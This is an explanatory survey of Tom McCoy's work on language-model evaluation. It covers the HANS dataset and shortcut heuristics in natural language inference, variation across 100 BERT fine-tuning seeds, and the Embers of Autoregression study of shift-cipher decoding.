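# Tom McCoy's influence on research into shortcut learning and on how language models are tested

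## The HANS dataset and the study of shortcuts, 2019–2026

Tom McCoy is a computational linguist who studies what neural networks learn about language, and whether a high test score reflects the ability the test is meant to measure. He was at Johns Hopkins University when *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced the HANS dataset. Researchers still use HANS to check for one way a model can score well without having the intended ability.

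HANS stands for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. The usual version has three possible answers: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes it false, and neutral if it does neither. For years researchers treated NLI as a general test of language understanding, and the standard training set was MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), about 393,000 sentence pairs that crowdworkers helped write. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, was one of the best performers. It first learned from a very large body of text by filling in missing words. Researchers then fine-tuned it on MNLI, which means they trained it further on examples of that task, and it answered 84% of the test pairs correctly.

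That figure comes from an in-distribution test, whose examples are new but come from the same process as the training examples. Such a test cannot distinguish between decision rules that give the same answers on those examples. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by location. A shortcut is a rule like this, which works on the standard test but fails when conditions change. Detecting one requires an out-of-distribution test, whose examples differ systematically from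 the training examples.

Other researchers had found shortcuts in NLI before McCoy. In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues, and separately Poliak and colleagues, showed that a classifier given only the hypothesis could do far better than chance on NLI datasets, even though the question has no answer without the premise. The classifier could do this because single words predicted the labels. "Not", for instance, was common in the contradictions that crowdworkers wrote. Naik and colleagues had also found signs that models relied on word overlap between the two sentences. McCoy and his co-authors moved from words to sentence structure. They stated in advance which structural rules a model might learn, then built a test that any model following those rules would fail.

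### Three heuristics

McCoy and colleagues call the shortcuts heuristics. They proposed three, and counted how many MNLI training pairs support and contradict each one.

| Heuristic | Rule: a premise implies... | A pair where the rule fails | MNLI pairs for | MNLI pairs against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence built from its words | The doctors visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctors. | 2,158 | 261 |
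| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The senator near the lawyer danced. / The lawyer danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause within it | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. / The actor slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

Each rule is a special case of the one above it, so every pair counted under one rule is also counted under the rule above. The counts also explain why training favours these rules. Lexical overlap gives the right answer on about 89% of the MNLI pairs to which it applies, so a model gains little by finding anything better. The 261 exceptions are weaker evidence against the rule than their number suggests, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A model can handle those cases with another shortcut, labelling every such pair a contradiction.

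For each heuristic, the researchers wrote ten templates, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for 30,000 in all. They chose a vocabulary in which any noun could plausibly do or undergo the actions described, so a model cannot succeed by rejecting absurd hypotheses. Where a pair depends on a verb taking a particular construction, the verb occurs in that construction at least 50 times in MNLI, which makes unfamiliarity a less likely explanation for failure. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these sentences.

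Every hypothesis in HANS fits one of the rules, so a model that follows the rules always answers "entailment". It scores 100% on the half of the dataset where that answer is correct and 0% on the other half. Its overall score is 50%, the same as random guessing would average.

### Results and retraining

McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI: one that ignores word order, one that processes words in sequence, one that works from a parse tree, and BERT. Their MNLI accuracy ranged from 67% to 84%. On the HANS pairs where the heuristics give the right answer, every model scored at least 93%. On the pairs where the heuristics give the wrong answer, nine of the twelve scores (four models, three heuristics) were below 10%, and the highest was BERT's 16%, on both lexical overlap and constituent pairs, compared with 50% for chance. BERT was always wrong when the hypothesis only swapped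 the subject and object of the premise.

HANS is hard for people too, though in a different way. Three linguists averaged 97%, but crowdworkers averaged only 76%, compared with 92% for the same population on MNLI. The 76% is slightly inflated because it covers only the 95 participants who answered simple control questions correctly and excludes the 105 who did not. The three heuristics probably didn't cause the crowdworkers' errors, since they scored about the same where the answer was entailment (75%) as where it was not (77%).

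The researchers then retrained each model on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates, which enlarged the training set by about 8%. BERT and the sequence model rose to 100% on the misleading cases of all three heuristics, and BERT's MNLI accuracy did not fall. The model that ignores word order still scored only 26% on the misleading lexical overlap pairs, because who visited whom depends on word order.

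To check whether the models had reached near-perfect scores by memorizing the templates, McCoy and colleagues repeated the retraining with six of the thirty templates left out at a time and tested on those six. Some of the learning carried over. On misleading pairs with relative clauses, BERT scored 18% when trained on MNLI alone and 84% after retraining without that template. In other cases it got worse. BERT had always recognized that "The authors were supported by the tourists" implies "The tourists supported the authors", but its accuracy dropped from 100% to 0% when this template was withheld. The remaining training pairs included passives with the answer "non-entailment", and the model had apparently learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means "non-entailment". On an outside dataset of comparative sentences with full word overlap, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy from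 28% to 73% on short misleading pairs but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

Most of the evidence suggests that the models failed because of their training data rather than their design. The same architectures succeeded once the rules no longer worked on the training set. Other work had shown that BERT could match verbs with their subjects, so it probably had the grammatical information but had not learned to apply it to inference. Design also had some effect, since the parse-tree model did somewhat better than the two simpler ones on subsequence and constituent pairs after training on the same data.

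Pretraining, the general learning that comes before fine-tuning, also affects how a model performs on HANS, but the 2019 experiments could not isolate its effect. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, cite a comparison in which RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT with a different pretraining procedure, beat BERT on HANS by around 20%. So how far a model followed MNLI's skewed counts depended partly on what it had learned in pretraining.

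### Surveys, debiasing methods and borrowed designs

The two surveys give HANS very different weight. Geirhos and colleagues grouped failures from image recognition, language, game playing and hiring software under the name shortcut learning, and recommended that out-of-distribution tests become the rule. They cite the HANS paper as one of four references for the point that language models depend on features such as word length. They don't include HANS in their list of exemplary out-of-distribution benchmarks, where the language entry is a test of argument comprehension by Niven and Kao. McCoy and his co-authors had reached much the same conclusion about testing a year earlier, but such a citation is weak evidence that they influenced Geirhos and colleagues, who had their own out-of-distribution tests from work on vision. Du and colleagues, by contrast, use HANS as their first example of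 an out-of-distribution test, and describe a later test set for fact-checking as sharing its philosophy.

Researchers trying to fix the problem used HANS more heavily. Debiasing methods alter training so that a model relies less on a shortcut. In a product of experts, for example, the main model trains alongside a deliberately weak one that picks up mostly shortcuts, so learning the same shortcuts in the main model does less to reduce the training loss. Researchers tested such methods by whether they raised scores on HANS, and they still do. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) reports a rise from 54.3% to 71.9%, in a setting where the most obvious overlap and negation examples had already been removed from the training data. *UNMASK* (2026) also includes HANS in its comparisons, with ordinary BERT at 52.4%.

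A higher score of this kind is ambiguous, however, because a debiased model may have replaced word overlap with another shortcut that HANS does not test. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) built datasets that each had a known shortcut and a hidden one, and applied three popular debiasing methods against the known shortcut. They measured each shortcut's influence on a scale where 0.5 means no influence and 1 means that the shortcut fully predicts the answer. In a task about synonyms and antonyms, a method that gives less weight to training examples that can be solved with the known shortcut cut that shortcut's influence from 0.90 to 0.49. The hidden shortcut's influence rose from 0.75 to almost 1, and accuracy on examples with neither shortcut stayed near 67%. One of the three methods, confidence regularization, caused less of this switching. The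 experiments did not use HANS, but they reproduced under controlled conditions what happened to BERT with passives.

Some researchers have reused the design of HANS without its data. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) is a small example. It describes an NLI method that turns the premise into a picture. To test it, the researchers wrote artificial sentence pairs in which word overlap is the same whether or not the hypothesis follows, and they credit McCoy's paper as an inspiration.

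### Large language models on HANS

Large language models answer from a written prompt, usually without fine-tuning on MNLI, so MNLI's lopsided counts no longer explain their failures as directly. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) assembled a Shortcut Suite that covers six shortcuts, including three from HANS with 3,000 pairs each. The table gives some of their results as percentages correct. The last three columns cover only the HANS pairs where the heuristic gives the wrong answer.

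| Model | MNLI examples in the prompt | Ordinary MNLI pairs | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | none | 85.6 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | none | 56.7 | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | three | 61.7 | 38.7 | 23.3 | 9.3 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | none | 57.7 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | three | 57.8 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | three | 35.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

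GPT-4 no longer made errors based on lexical overlap, but it still failed a fifth to a quarter of the cases testing the narrower subsequence and constituent rules. When Yuan and colleagues asked it to reason step by step, its constituent score rose to 94%, but its subsequence score fell to 61.3%.

The weaker models are harder to interpret. Three random MNLI examples in the prompt were enough to produce results similar to BERT's in 2019, but those examples were very unlikely to include one that illustrates the overlap rule. They may instead have made the models more likely to answer "entailment" regardless of the pair. ChatGLM3 got 100% on the HANS pairs where "entailment" was correct but only 35.6% on ordinary MNLI pairs, barely above the one in three expected from guessing, because it was giving the same answer to nearly everything. HANS alone cannot distinguish this behavior from reliance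 on word overlap, because all its pairs have overlap.

Another worry with large models is contamination, the presence of test material in the training data. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) ran HANS and four other NLI tests on six Llama and Mistral models. HANS and three of the other tests gave poor results until the prompt contained at least one worked example. To check for contamination, they trained two Llama-style models from scratch and searched the training text for eight-token sequences from the test items. They found few or no matches for HANS, so memorization is an unlikely source of good scores in those two models. The check does not extend to closed models such as GPT-4. HANS has been used more in academic research than in developers' own evaluations. Madaan and colleagues observe that, among the papers announcing major large language models, only GPT-3's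 reported an NLI score, on a different test.

More recent scores continue the upward trend. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) measured GPT-4o at 82% on HANS overall with no examples in the prompt, compared with 52% for fine-tuned BERT. GPT-4o therefore scored above McCoy's crowdworkers but below his linguists. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) lists the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B at 98.9% where the answer is entailment and 42.3% where it is not, a milder form of the imbalance seen in earlier models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and these figures don't show how well the leading systems of late 2026 handle such sentences.

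Researchers have also used HANS to study other questions. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, suspected that training a model on machine-written examples would make it rely more on its existing shortcuts. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MNLI, trained it further on pairs written by another copy of the model, and tested it on HANS. The expected pattern, with MNLI scores rising as HANS scores fell, appeared clearly in only one of six starting conditions. When they deliberately selected synthetic pairs in which overlap always meant entailment, accuracy on the misleading pairs fell towards zero, so HANS could detect the effect. Pavlick is a co-author of the HANS paper, and Min wrote a later paper with McCoy, so part of this reuse comes from McCoy's collaborators.

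The best evidence on models from 2026 concerns a different family of shortcuts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all the nouns from NLI pairs and tested eight large language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, on what was left. People find many sentences impossible to judge without their nouns. The models that answer directly, along with a fine-tuned relative of BERT, still kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI. They kept only 14–29% on ANLI, which was designed to be free of easy cues. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasons before it answers, kept about the same share on both, but it was tested on only 400 items per task.

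To rule out memorization, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis collected 368 new pairs that could not have been in any model's training data. All eight models did better on the pairs in MNLI's style than on those without its telltale words. The two researchers cite HANS but do not test on it, and their method comes from the earlier work on single words. Their result still supports the suspicion behind HANS, that a model's MNLI score depends a good deal on patterns specific to that dataset.

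### Bowman and Dahl's objections

The sharpest criticism of this kind of research came from Samuel Bowman, who had helped to create MNLI. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) lists the HANS paper among the surprising negative results that exposed inflated claims about language models, and he welcomes the more careful testing that followed. But he objects that researchers go on citing the failures of old models as if they were limits of new ones. His case study is a 2017 paper by Jia and Liang, who fooled reading-comprehension systems by adding distracting sentences to the text. The best system in that paper scored 39 on the harder version of the test, and by 2019 a newer model scored 69, yet researchers continued to cite the original result as a fact about current systems. Bowman also sampled ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed language models. None examined a model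 newer than summer 2019, and five examined only BERT.

The HANS results can also be cited without saying how old the models were. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, for example, write that McCoy and colleagues show that "NLI models rely heavily on lexical overlap heuristics", without adding that the models date from 2018 or before. Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was set up to trick it. The 2019 results came from BERT and three older designs. BERT was not much weaker than the best model available at the time, and HANS was set up to trick the models.

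Bowman also objects to test sets that people build by collecting a model's own mistakes. Any model that makes errors will score zero on a collection of them, so the score does not measure its ability. This objection does not directly apply to HANS, because McCoy and his co-authors based their templates on hypotheses about what models might have learned. A model without the heuristics could have passed, as BERT did after retraining. Still, they chose half of the pairs because the heuristics fail on them. BERT's scores on that half are evidence of a specific fault, not an estimate of how often it goes wrong on ordinary sentences.

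In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue against replacing in-distribution benchmarks with adversarial, out-of-distribution ones as the general measure of progress. They accept that leading systems fail on simple cases, citing HANS as evidence, and that expert-written datasets can diagnose particular failures. But they argue that adversarial, out-of-distribution tests guarantee low scores while obscuring the abilities a benchmark should measure, and that tests built from one model's errors reward a new model for being different rather than better. They would rather repair ordinary benchmarks with better data, more reliable labels and enough examples to detect small differences.

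That is close to the opposite of what Geirhos and colleagues recommended a year earlier. HANS falls between the two positions because McCoy and colleagues offered it both as a diagnosis and as a way to measure progress, and the objection applies to the second use. When Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o a diagram of each sentence's meaning along with the sentence, its HANS score rose from 82% to 87%, but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences and made the model more likely to answer "non-entailment", which raises scores on HANS.

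## Repeated training runs and memorized text, 2019–2026

The HANS paper gave one score for BERT on each kind of sentence pair. Training involves random choices, so one score cannot show whether a failure comes from the model's design and training data or partly from luck. A random seed is the number that fixes those choices, such as some of the network's initial weights (its adjustable numbers) and the order of the training examples, so the same training program produces a different model when the seed changes. To see how much the seed matters, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times and tested every copy on HANS in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*.

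### One hundred BERTs

All 100 copies started from the same pretrained BERT and learned from the same examples. They differed only in the order of those examples and in the initial weights of the classifier, the small final layer that turns BERT's output into a label. On MNLI's development set, which the researchers used only for testing, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The copies also agreed on most individual pairs, with all 100 right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and all 100 wrong on 526.

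HANS has six categories, covering the cases where each of three heuristics gives the right answer and the cases where it gives the wrong one. The copies performed fairly consistently in five of them. In the sixth, where the lexical overlap heuristic gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The table breaks down that category by sentence type, in percent.

| Type | Example of a misleading pair | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
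|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The doctor visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. / The doctors saw the manager. | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. / The author saw the judge. | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. / The athlete saw the judge. | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
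| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. / The student stopped the doctor. | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The HANS paper had reported that BERT scored 39% on the conjunction pairs. That score was fairly typical, but another seed could have given 12% or 72%, and readers would have drawn very different conclusions about how BERT handles conjunctions. The paper's 0% on subject-object swaps was less typical, since it equals the lowest score among the 100 copies. The average copy still did much worse than chance on swaps, so the paper's main conclusion holds.

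Comparing two architectures is harder still, because both scores vary. If each architecture's accuracy on swaps has a standard deviation of 0.17, as BERT's does, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of 0.17 × √2, or 0.24. About 95% of chance differences fall within 1.96 standard deviations, so a gap has to reach about 0.47 to be distinguishable from chance. With n runs of each architecture, the threshold is 1.96 × 0.17 × √(2/n), which is about 0.21 for five runs. Detecting a gap of 0.10 would take 23 runs of each. The calculation assumes a normal distribution, which fits only roughly because accuracy cannot fall below zero and the mean is barely more than one standard deviation above it.

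Weber and colleagues had already found this kind of variation in a 2018 experiment, which McCoy and colleagues cite. They trained 50 networks to replace symbols in a sequence. All the networks scored above 99% on the in-distribution test, but their scores on one of the out-of-distribution tests ranged from near 0% to over 90%. That task and others like it were artificial, and researchers had deliberately left certain examples out of the training data. The BERT study found the same kind of variation with an ordinary dataset of natural language.

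### Many equally good solutions

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of its error on the training examples. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima, meaning settings of the weights that no small change would improve. Many of these do equally well on MNLI but handle unusual sentences differently, and the one a copy reaches depends more or less arbitrarily on its initial weights and the order of the examples.

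They propose two remedies: a model with stronger inductive biases (built-in preferences for some kinds of rule over others), and training data that covers more linguistic phenomena, so that fewer minima fail to account for them. They tested neither, although the retraining experiment in the HANS paper is some evidence for the second.

The researchers released all 100 models, which allowed others to test the explanation. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) sorted MNLI models by whether the loss stays low along a straight line between one model's weights and another's. The models fell into two basins, or regions of low loss. Models in the smaller basin relied on word overlap regardless of order, while those in the larger one were sensitive to sentence structure but tended to pick up shortcuts that depend on it, such as the constituent heuristic. *Understanding the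 Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) compared the internal representations of McCoy's models and found that the better and worse ones differed mainly in BERT's later layers. Both results support the idea of distinct minima, though these seem to fall into a few groups.

Larger models also helped. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022), the large version of RoBERTa reached a median of 96% on the lexical overlap part of HANS. The evidence for longer training is weaker. Between early and late fine-tuning, the smaller BERT's accuracy rose from 3.6% to 43.5% on pairs where word overlap is misleading, but fell from 97.3% to 62.0% on pairs where the heuristic is right. The average of the two scores hardly changed, so much of the apparent gain may come from answering "entailment" less often.

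### Why the test matters

Part of the instability comes from HANS itself. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained several models ten times each and tested them on a wide range of NLI datasets. McCoy's paper describes their study as concurrent, but they name his 2019 preprint as the finding that raised their concerns, so his work influenced theirs. Scores on MNLI barely varied between runs. The highest and lowest runs were about 4 points apart on HANS as a whole and about 10 points apart on a test of numerical reasoning. The HANS gap is much smaller than the one McCoy reported because it averages over all the sentence types, most of which are stable.

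Zhou and colleagues split the variance of a model's accuracy into two parts. For a test of N examples,

variance of accuracy = (1/N²) × (sum of each example's variance) + (2/N²) × (sum of the covariances between pairs of examples).

The first part is large when a model's answers to individual examples change from run to run, and the second is large when answers to different examples change together. For BERT on MNLI, the total standard deviation was 0.24 points, and the first part alone would have produced 0.18. On HANS, the total was 1.51 points, and the first part alone would have produced only 0.10. Nearly all the variation on HANS came from answers changing together, because the model treats sentences from the same template much alike.

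This effect is strong in McCoy's results for swaps. If each of the 1,000 swap pairs were an independent question with a 19% chance of a correct answer, the standard deviation between runs would be 1.2 points. It was actually 17 points, which is what a test of about five independent questions would produce. The extra pairs therefore add very little information about how training runs differ.

Zhou and colleagues found no easy way to reduce the variation between runs. They used 80% of HANS to choose the best version of each BERT model, then tested that version on the other 20%. The average score rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation stayed at about 1.5 points. They recommended that researchers run a model several times and report both parts of the variance, and that designers of tests like HANS use more varied sentences.

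The same formula helps to explain an apparently opposite result in image recognition. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (first titled "Calibrated Chaos"), Jordan (2023) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. Jordan did 60,000 runs at each of four training lengths. At the longest, the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the test pictures into two halves. The runs that scored in the top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points. They were therefore hardly better classifiers, and had mostly been lucky on the pictures in the first half.

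In these experiments, the errors on different pictures were almost independent. The first part of the variance formula alone predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. For a test like this, a single run gives a good idea of how well the training method works.

This is consistent with the BERT study. Jordan tested on pictures of the same kind as the training pictures, and McCoy's BERTs hardly varied on the equivalent test, MNLI. Jordan also names two exceptions where runs differ in real quality: unstable training, as with the large version of BERT, and a shift between training and test data. HANS is an example of such a shift.

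### Underspecification and released sets of seeds

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on the in-distribution test but may behave differently elsewhere. They contrast this with a structural failure, in which the shortcut improves the in-distribution score, so every well-trained model should learn it. The lopsided MNLI counts in the HANS paper suggest a structural failure. The 100 BERTs suggest that underspecification was also involved, since some copies partly avoided the overlap shortcut without losing accuracy on MNLI.

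D'Amour and colleagues replicated McCoy's result, crediting him, and extended it to pretraining. They pretrained the large version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each model on MNLI 20 times. Accuracy on MNLI's main test stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%. HANS scores varied more and depended on both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. McCoy and his co-authors had expected pretraining to add variation but had kept it fixed. The correlation between MNLI and HANS scores was only 0.07, so picking the model with the best MNLI score would not help to find one that does well on HANS.

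NLI is only one of their examples. They found similar variation in medical imaging and in predictions from health records, and they built on older research about sets of equally accurate models. They cited McCoy's study in support of one part of their argument, but the general idea predates it.

Few academic groups can afford to pretrain a model many times. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 versions of BERT that Google had pretrained with different seeds. Pretraining each version took about four and a half days on 16 specialized chips. Linzen and Pavlick, who wrote the HANS paper with McCoy, are coauthors, as is D'Amour. The paper distinguishes between claims about one trained model and claims about the procedure that produced it. An experiment on the original BERT supports only claims about that model, however many test questions it uses.

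Sellam and colleagues offer a statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, for claims about the procedure. It draws random samples from the 25 models and from the test questions, allowing repeats, then calculates the sampled models' average score on those questions. It repeats this many times. The spread of the averages shows how uncertain the result is, given the limited numbers of both models and questions. To test a change to BERT, researchers can apply it to each of the 25 models and compare each changed model with its original, which removes some of the noise.

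Later releases cover models that generate text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights). Average accuracy was largely stable across runs, apart from two runs of the largest model whose loss jumped during training. Individual answers were less stable, and two runs of the same model agreed at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper cites the 100-BERT study only in a list of earlier work, which is weak evidence of influence.

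### Repeated runs in recent research

Scores on HANS still vary widely between seeds. *UNMASK* reports three runs of BERT debiased with a product of experts, which scored 50.9%, 74.7% and 37.4% on misleading lexical overlap pairs. Their standard deviation on MNLI was only 0.3 points. The average of 54.3% on the misleading pairs is far above the 9.5% for ordinary BERT, so the method probably helps, but how much is very uncertain. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the average score, based on these three runs, extends from about 7% to 100%.

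The comparison with simpler ways of finding shortcuts is weaker still. To save computing time, the researchers ran the simpler methods with only one seed, and those methods scored about 40%. UNMASK scored higher than that with the same seed, but lower with its worst seed. The researchers report all three scores and warn readers not to treat the comparison as a fair test of the difference.

Other recent work shows that repeating training runs is far from universal. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had ranked training recipes by single scores on a 1,000-question test. When the researchers repeated a recipe with new seeds, the scores varied about twice as much as the usual 3.4-point margin of error would suggest, so some of the differences they had been reporting were too small to mean anything.

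*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) found no study that had compared the internal changes that reinforcement learning causes in a model against the variation between repeated training runs. It cites one experiment in which, of 146 internal features, the one that seemed to change most ranked first in only one of five runs.

Repeated training runs are hardest to arrange for the largest models, which a company may train only once. One run is enough for a claim about that model alone, such as a claim that GPT-4 fails some of the constituent pairs in HANS. Concluding that the model's size or training method caused the failures requires more runs, since a second one might have turned out differently. Asking the same model each question several times does not solve this, because it measures randomness in the answers rather than in the training.

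Repeating only the end of training is a partial substitute for repeating full runs. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports single runs because of their cost, but it repeats the last tenth of training three times for a 1.6-billion-parameter model. The ten-benchmark average had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. This probably understates the variation between full runs, because the three versions shared the first 90% of their training. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), eight full runs of 1.3-billion-parameter models varied greatly on many benchmarks, and substantial variation remained when only the initial weights differed.

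Another option is to repeat full runs of a smaller model and assume that larger ones behave similarly. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) did this at 3 billion parameters, to test whether a first stage of training on artificial sequences helps a model learn language. Across three seeds, the average benchmark score rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, while the effect on BLiMP, a test of grammar, ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. The 100 BERTs had also varied more on a narrow test of grammar than in their overall score.

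### Memorized text

A score that stays the same in every run can still mislead if the model has seen the answers. McCoy's RAVEN project examines a related issue in generated text, namely how much of what a language model writes is new and how much already appears in its training text. A fluent sentence is weaker evidence that a model has learned to build sentences if the model copied it.

Designers of tests face the same problem when questions end up in the training data. One way to deal with it is to search the training text for passages from the test, as Madaan and colleagues did for HANS. This requires access to the training data, and a search for exact matches misses paraphrases. Another is to write new questions in the style of the old ones, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did for NLI. A lower score on the new questions may point to memorization, but only if they are as hard as the originals.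 These methods test for contamination, while RAVEN is about the originality of a model's output, so the fact that both concern memorization is not evidence that one led to the other.

The third approach is to generate new questions from a template by changing the names or numbers. Remembering the published answers then doesn't help a model, but it may still have learned the template, as BERT partly did in the HANS retraining experiment.

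## Embers of Autoregression and altered versions of familiar tasks, 2023–2024

Changing the task itself is a harder test than changing the names or numbers in a question, because it shows whether the model has learned a general method. Someone who can put a list of words in alphabetical order can usually put it in reverse alphabetical order too. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that large language models would do much worse on the less familiar version of a task, and tried to explain why.

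The 2023 preprint covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, came out in October 2024 and added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Both versions use 11 tasks. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the scores show how language models performed in 2023 and early 2024.

### Starting from the training task

Many evaluations start from abilities that matter in people. OpenAI, for instance, reported GPT-4's results on the SAT and other exams written for humans. McCoy and colleagues agree that such tests are useful, but a test designed for people may reveal only the kinds of mistakes people make. Someone testing whether a model can decode a cipher would probably not think to check whether it does worse when the hidden message is an odd sentence.

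*Embers of Autoregression* suggests analyzing a system by starting from the problem it developed to solve, an approach it calls teleological, after the Greek word for goal. It gives the example of Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds and have to find them again. A biologist would therefore expect them to have good spatial memory, and in experiments they do better on spatial memory tasks than scrub jays, a related species that depends less on stored seeds.

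A large language model spends most of its training on autoregression, which means predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from those before it. The text comes mostly from the internet. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected three kinds of probability to affect a model's accuracy, even on questions with a single correct answer:

- task probability, or how often the training text illustrates the task
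- output probability, or how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, apart from the question
- input probability, or how likely the material in the question is as a piece of text

HANS was an earlier test built from a predicted failure, and the preprint notes the resemblance.

Chat models also go through instruction tuning, a later stage of training that teaches them to respond as people want. McCoy and colleagues left this stage out of their analysis because it is much shorter than the earlier training, and they assumed that it shapes a model less. Their experiments don't test that assumption. Testing it would require comparing the same model before and after instruction tuning.

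### The Bayesian argument

The main example in "Embers of Autoregression" is the shift cipher. A shift of 13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. The reader decodes the message by counting back 13 places. For example, "Fgnl urer" decodes to "Stay here", since counting back 13 places from F goes past A and ends at S, and the other letters are decoded the same way. With a shift of 12, the same phrase would be "Efmk tqdq", and the reader would count back 12 places. The method is the same for all 25 possible shifts.

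Let P(output | input) stand for how probable an answer is once the question is known. A model that always gives its most probable answer picks the one for which this value is largest. Bayes' rule breaks the value into parts:

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input).

P(input) is the same for every candidate answer, so the best candidate has the largest P(input | output) × P(output). The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well the candidate fits the input, and the second, the prior, is the output probability.

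A shift cipher problem has only one correct answer, so the likelihood should be zero for every other answer and the prior should make no difference. But a model learns the cipher from examples, and its estimates are imperfect. If it gives wrong answers even a small likelihood, a strong prior can lead it to choose one of them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct word in a sentence is "chanted", but "changed" would be 100 times as likely there. With a shift of 13, their encoded forms, "punagrq" and "punatrq", differ by one letter. A perfect decoder assigns a likelihood of 1 to "chanted" and 0 to "changed", but an imperfect one might assign 0.9 and 0.02. Multiplying by the relative priors gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.02 × 100 = 2 for "changed", so the imperfect decoder chooses the wrong word.

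McCoy and colleagues use this calculation to predict how a model will behave, including on rare tasks, but do not claim that the model carries it out. A model that has seen few examples of a task will have poorer likelihood estimates, so it should make more mistakes and depend more on the prior.

### Results on ciphers

To vary the output probability, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news service. They made a less likely version of each by replacing some of its words, and a very unlikely version by shuffling the words of the altered sentence. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones. The encoded messages were about equally improbable in all three groups, so the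 difference in accuracy was probably due to the probability of the answers.

In another experiment, McCoy and his colleagues changed one word of a likely sentence to a similar but less plausible word. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 restored the plausible word more often than they gave the correct one. GPT-4, for example, decoded "their names were chanted for security reasons" as "their names were changed for security reasons". People might make this mistake too. The preprint cites a study in which people often took "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the mother gave the candle to the daughter.

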